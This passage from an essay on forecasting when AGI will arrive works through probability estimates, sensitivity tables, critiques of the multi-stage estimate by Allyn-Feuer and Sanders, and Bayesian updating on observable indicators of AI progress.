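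Using a single value for the window also overstates the probability. The estimate from past technologies was one to eight years, with a median of about three, and a three-year window gives a 34% chance of AGI by 2035. If the window is equally likely to be one, three or eight years, the chance is only 28%, because an eight-year window nearly rules out AGI by 2035 and a one-year window doesn't raise the chance enough to compensate. Uncertainty about the wait has the opposite effect. If the median wait is equally likely to be five or twenty years, the chance with a three-year window rises from 34% to 38%.

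### Mixing the two routes

Suppose there are even odds that current methods are enough for AGI, and that if they are, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The 70% is a guess about whether the measured trends will continue and carry over to work that no program can grade. The total is then:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × P

With a ten-year wait, this gives 56% for a one-year window, 52% for a three-year window and 47% for a five-year window. The window matters less here than in the previous table because it affects only one of the two routes.

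The routes overlap slightly. If current methods would reach AGI only in 2040, a new idea could still produce it sooner. Treating the two routes as independent raises the 70% to 80% and raises the total with a three-year window from 52% to 57%. The calculations below assume that the 70% already accounts for this overlap.

80,000 Hours gives a higher estimate, about 70% for transformative AI before 2036 if there is no major pause. To get a similar total here, a forecaster could assume a two-thirds chance that current methods are enough and raise the 70% used above to 90%, which gives 71%.

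### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 52% forecast and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if current methods are enough | 40% | 37% | 90% | 62% |
| Median wait for the missing idea | 20 years | 44% | 5 years | 63% |
| Chance that current methods are enough | 25% | 43% | 75% | 61% |
| Development window | 8 years | 38% | 1 year | 56% |
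| Number of independent core problems | Three | 37% | One | 52% |

Varying the chance of AGI by 2035 on the current-methods route moves the total most, by 25 points. The next three inputs each move it by 18 or 19 points, so their order depends on the range the forecaster allows for each. Shifting ten points of weight from one route to the other moves the total by less than four points, because the two routes' chances of AGI by 2035 differ by 36 points.

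In practice the inputs move together. People who doubt that current methods are enough usually also expect a long wait for whatever replaces them.

| Input | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that current methods are enough | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if they are | 40% | 90% |
| Median wait for the missing idea | 20 years | 5 years |
| Development window | 5 years | 1 year |
| **Chance of AGI by the end of 2035** | **18%** | **85%** |

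None of these inputs is absurd, yet the results are 67 percentage points apart. With an eight-year window, the sceptic's total falls to 11%. This is at the bottom of the 11–14% range implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, though the panel was judging a stricter event.

The sceptic and the optimist would also need different evidence to change their minds. Accepting only the optimist's five-year wait would raise the sceptic's total from 18% to 42%, while accepting only the one-year window would raise it to 27%. The optimist's total depends little on the wait, since a twenty-year wait would lower it only from 85% to 77%. But it would drop to 45% if the optimist came to think that AGI by 2035 was only 40% likely even with current methods. A sceptic should therefore follow research on continual learning, and an optimist should look for signs that progress isn't carrying over to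 messy work.

The sceptic's five-year window rules out the new-insight route until the end of 2031, so the sceptic can give AGI before 2030 at most an 8% chance (20% of 40%). 80,000 Hours considers any probability below 10% for that date clearly overconfident.

### Multiplying many steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far lower figure in 2023, in an entry to a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, meaning AI that does nearly all human work, physical work included, for less than $25 an hour. Sanders worked on AI at OpenAI and had won the top prize in a technology forecasting tournament. They multiplied ten probabilities, each of which assumed success at the earlier steps:

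| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
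| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The paper's strict definition of AGI explains much of its low estimate. AGI as defined in this report needs no robots, and it can be expensive and scarce. Without the steps for cost, robots and mass production, the probabilities of the remaining seven steps multiply to 9%, which is still very low for 2043, eight years after 2035.

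Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy", because a forecaster who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. One critic of the estimate used the example of five random numbers, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2, because a high number can make up for a low one. AI development works partly like this, since better algorithms need fewer chips.

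Another critic pointed out that the outcome of one step changes the odds of the others. If chip production has already grown massively, much less of it probably depends on Taiwan, so a war there is less likely to derail AGI than it would be today. The authors called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have overestimated the chance of war derailing AGI.

The same critic noticed that the list includes five events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. Examples of the latter are an international race, an investment boom, or an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If each of these three has a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. The authors agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. But the critic conceded that if AGI is decades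 behind schedule, a race may not make up the lost time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated the main objections. They said their estimates already accounted for the links between steps, and that they would have put the probability of the growth in chips and power far below 46% if they had not assumed the earlier steps succeeded. They had also kept the steps general so that many different technical paths would satisfy them. Their defenders add that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and that businesses do it successfully all the time, for example to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something.

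The defenders are right about the arithmetic. The difficulty is in judging each step as if the earlier, unlikely steps had already gone well. People tend to base their estimates too much on present conditions, and the error compounds with every step. So 0.4% is probably much too low even for the strict event the paper defines, although the paper's list is a good reminder of what an optimistic forecast can leave out.

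Optimists can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to AGI and treating them as independent. If ten routes each have a 10% chance, this method gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. That figure is too high if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, because they will probably fail together.

### Counting AI's help twice

AI that speeds up research affects all the inputs, so a forecaster can easily count the same evidence more than once. After reading about Anthropic's acceleration, they might raise the 70% for current methods, halve the wait for the missing idea and shorten the development window. Each change could be right, but only if the figure it adjusts left out AI's help.

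Suppose the ten-year estimate of the wait came from researchers who already work 1.5 times as fast because of AI, and the forecaster expects that speedup to rise to 2 times. They would then work 1.33 times as fast as they do now, so the wait falls to 7.5 years and the total probability rises from 52% to 56%. Halving the wait to five years would give 63%, but the extra seven points would come entirely from counting today's AI help twice. The simplest way to avoid this error is to note beside each input how much AI help it assumes.

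### Wars, recessions and regulation

The 52% also depends on nothing going badly wrong in the outside world. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance in February 2025 that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of new AI chips. Developers could keep working with the chips they had, and new factories in America might restore some supply within a couple of years. A war could also lead governments to invest heavily in AI, so it would not necessarily delay AGI. A deep recession or a regulatory crackdown could also postpone large training runs by several years.

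Suppose there is a 30% chance of a disruption that delays everything by three years. If it happened, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 would fall from 34% to 19% on the new-insight route and might fall from 70% to 50% on the current-methods route. The combined chance across both routes would then be 34%. Accounting for the 30% chance of disruption, the overall forecast would drop from 52% to 47%.

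Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a much larger loss than five points, with disruptions removing more than 60% of the remaining probability. This is partly because they thought AGI would barely meet their deadline even if all went well, so almost any delay would make it miss. A forecaster who expects AGI around 2029 has years to spare. The right discount for disruptions therefore depends on the rest of the forecast.

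### A date without a spread

With a ten-year wait and a three-year window, the new-insight route has a median date at the end of 2039. It also gives a one in ten chance of AGI by mid-2031 and a one in ten chance that AGI comes after early 2063. Forecasters should report both chances along with the median, because people planning careers or laws need to know about them.

The combined forecast has its median in 2035 only because an early route and a late one happen to balance, and a modest change in their weights would move the median by years. The forecast is more informative if it gives the chance of AGI by 2035 on each route, the weight on each route and the total probability. A forecast of *safe* AGI also needs the chance that AGI built by then is safe.

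### What to watch for

A forecast is easier to correct if the forecaster says beforehand what would change it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses a post that does this in its title. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, would radically shorten his timelines if Claude Mythos had actually made Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

Steve Newman gave a longer list in his early 2025 piece *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He expected that reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models. He also wanted to see agents that scammers can't easily fool, and AI that can find brand guidelines and past campaign results in a company's files and use them to draft a marketing campaign. In his view, slow adoption because of regulation or habit would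 count against fast progress only if it also slowed AI development.

The five observations below would each favour one route or a shorter window. Each could also mislead.

| Observation | What it favours | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models succeed at four out of five week-long tasks that people grade | Current methods | Graders may miss subtle mistakes |
| After six months in a job, a model clearly beats a fresh copy with the same notes | Current methods if longer context did it, or an early understanding date if a new learning algorithm did | The job may be unusually repetitive |
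| Time horizons stop growing for a year while training compute keeps rising | New insight | METR may have run out of long tasks |
| A small system that never imitated human text does useful work that LLMs can't | New insight, with a shorter wait | It may be as narrow as AlphaZero |
| A new learning method works at full scale on the first attempt, as small experiments predicted | A shorter window | Slow tests on the job may still lie ahead |

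### Working an update

80,000 Hours extrapolates METR's trend to month-long tasks in 2028. If the trend also held for work that people grade, the first observation, week-long tasks by the end of 2027, would be on schedule. Suppose this observation has a 60% chance of occurring if current methods are enough for AGI, and a 20% chance if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Even odds become three to one, so the chance that current methods are enough rises from 50% to 75%. With the other inputs unchanged, the total probability of AGI by 2035 rises from 52% to 61%.

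The forecaster also has to update if the observation doesn't come. The chance of not seeing it is 40% if current methods are enough and 80% if they aren't, a ratio of one half. Not seeing it therefore lowers the chance that current methods are enough to 33%, and the total to 46%. Before the result is known, the forecaster has a 40% chance of ending up at 61% and a 60% chance of ending up at 46%, which averages to today's 52%, as it should.

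If nobody has found the missing idea by the end of 2027, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 on the new-insight route falls from 34% to 29%, because there is one less year left to find the idea.

Impressive news can have a likelihood ratio close to one if it was likely whether or not current methods are enough for AGI. Suppose AI proves another famous theorem next year, and that this was 90% likely if current methods are enough and 80% likely if they aren't. The ratio is 1.125, so a 50% probability that current methods are enough rises only to 53%.

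Two independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. But if longer time horizons and higher revenue both come from better coding agents, the second observation adds little to the first, and the probability should be much closer to 75%, the result of one observation alone.
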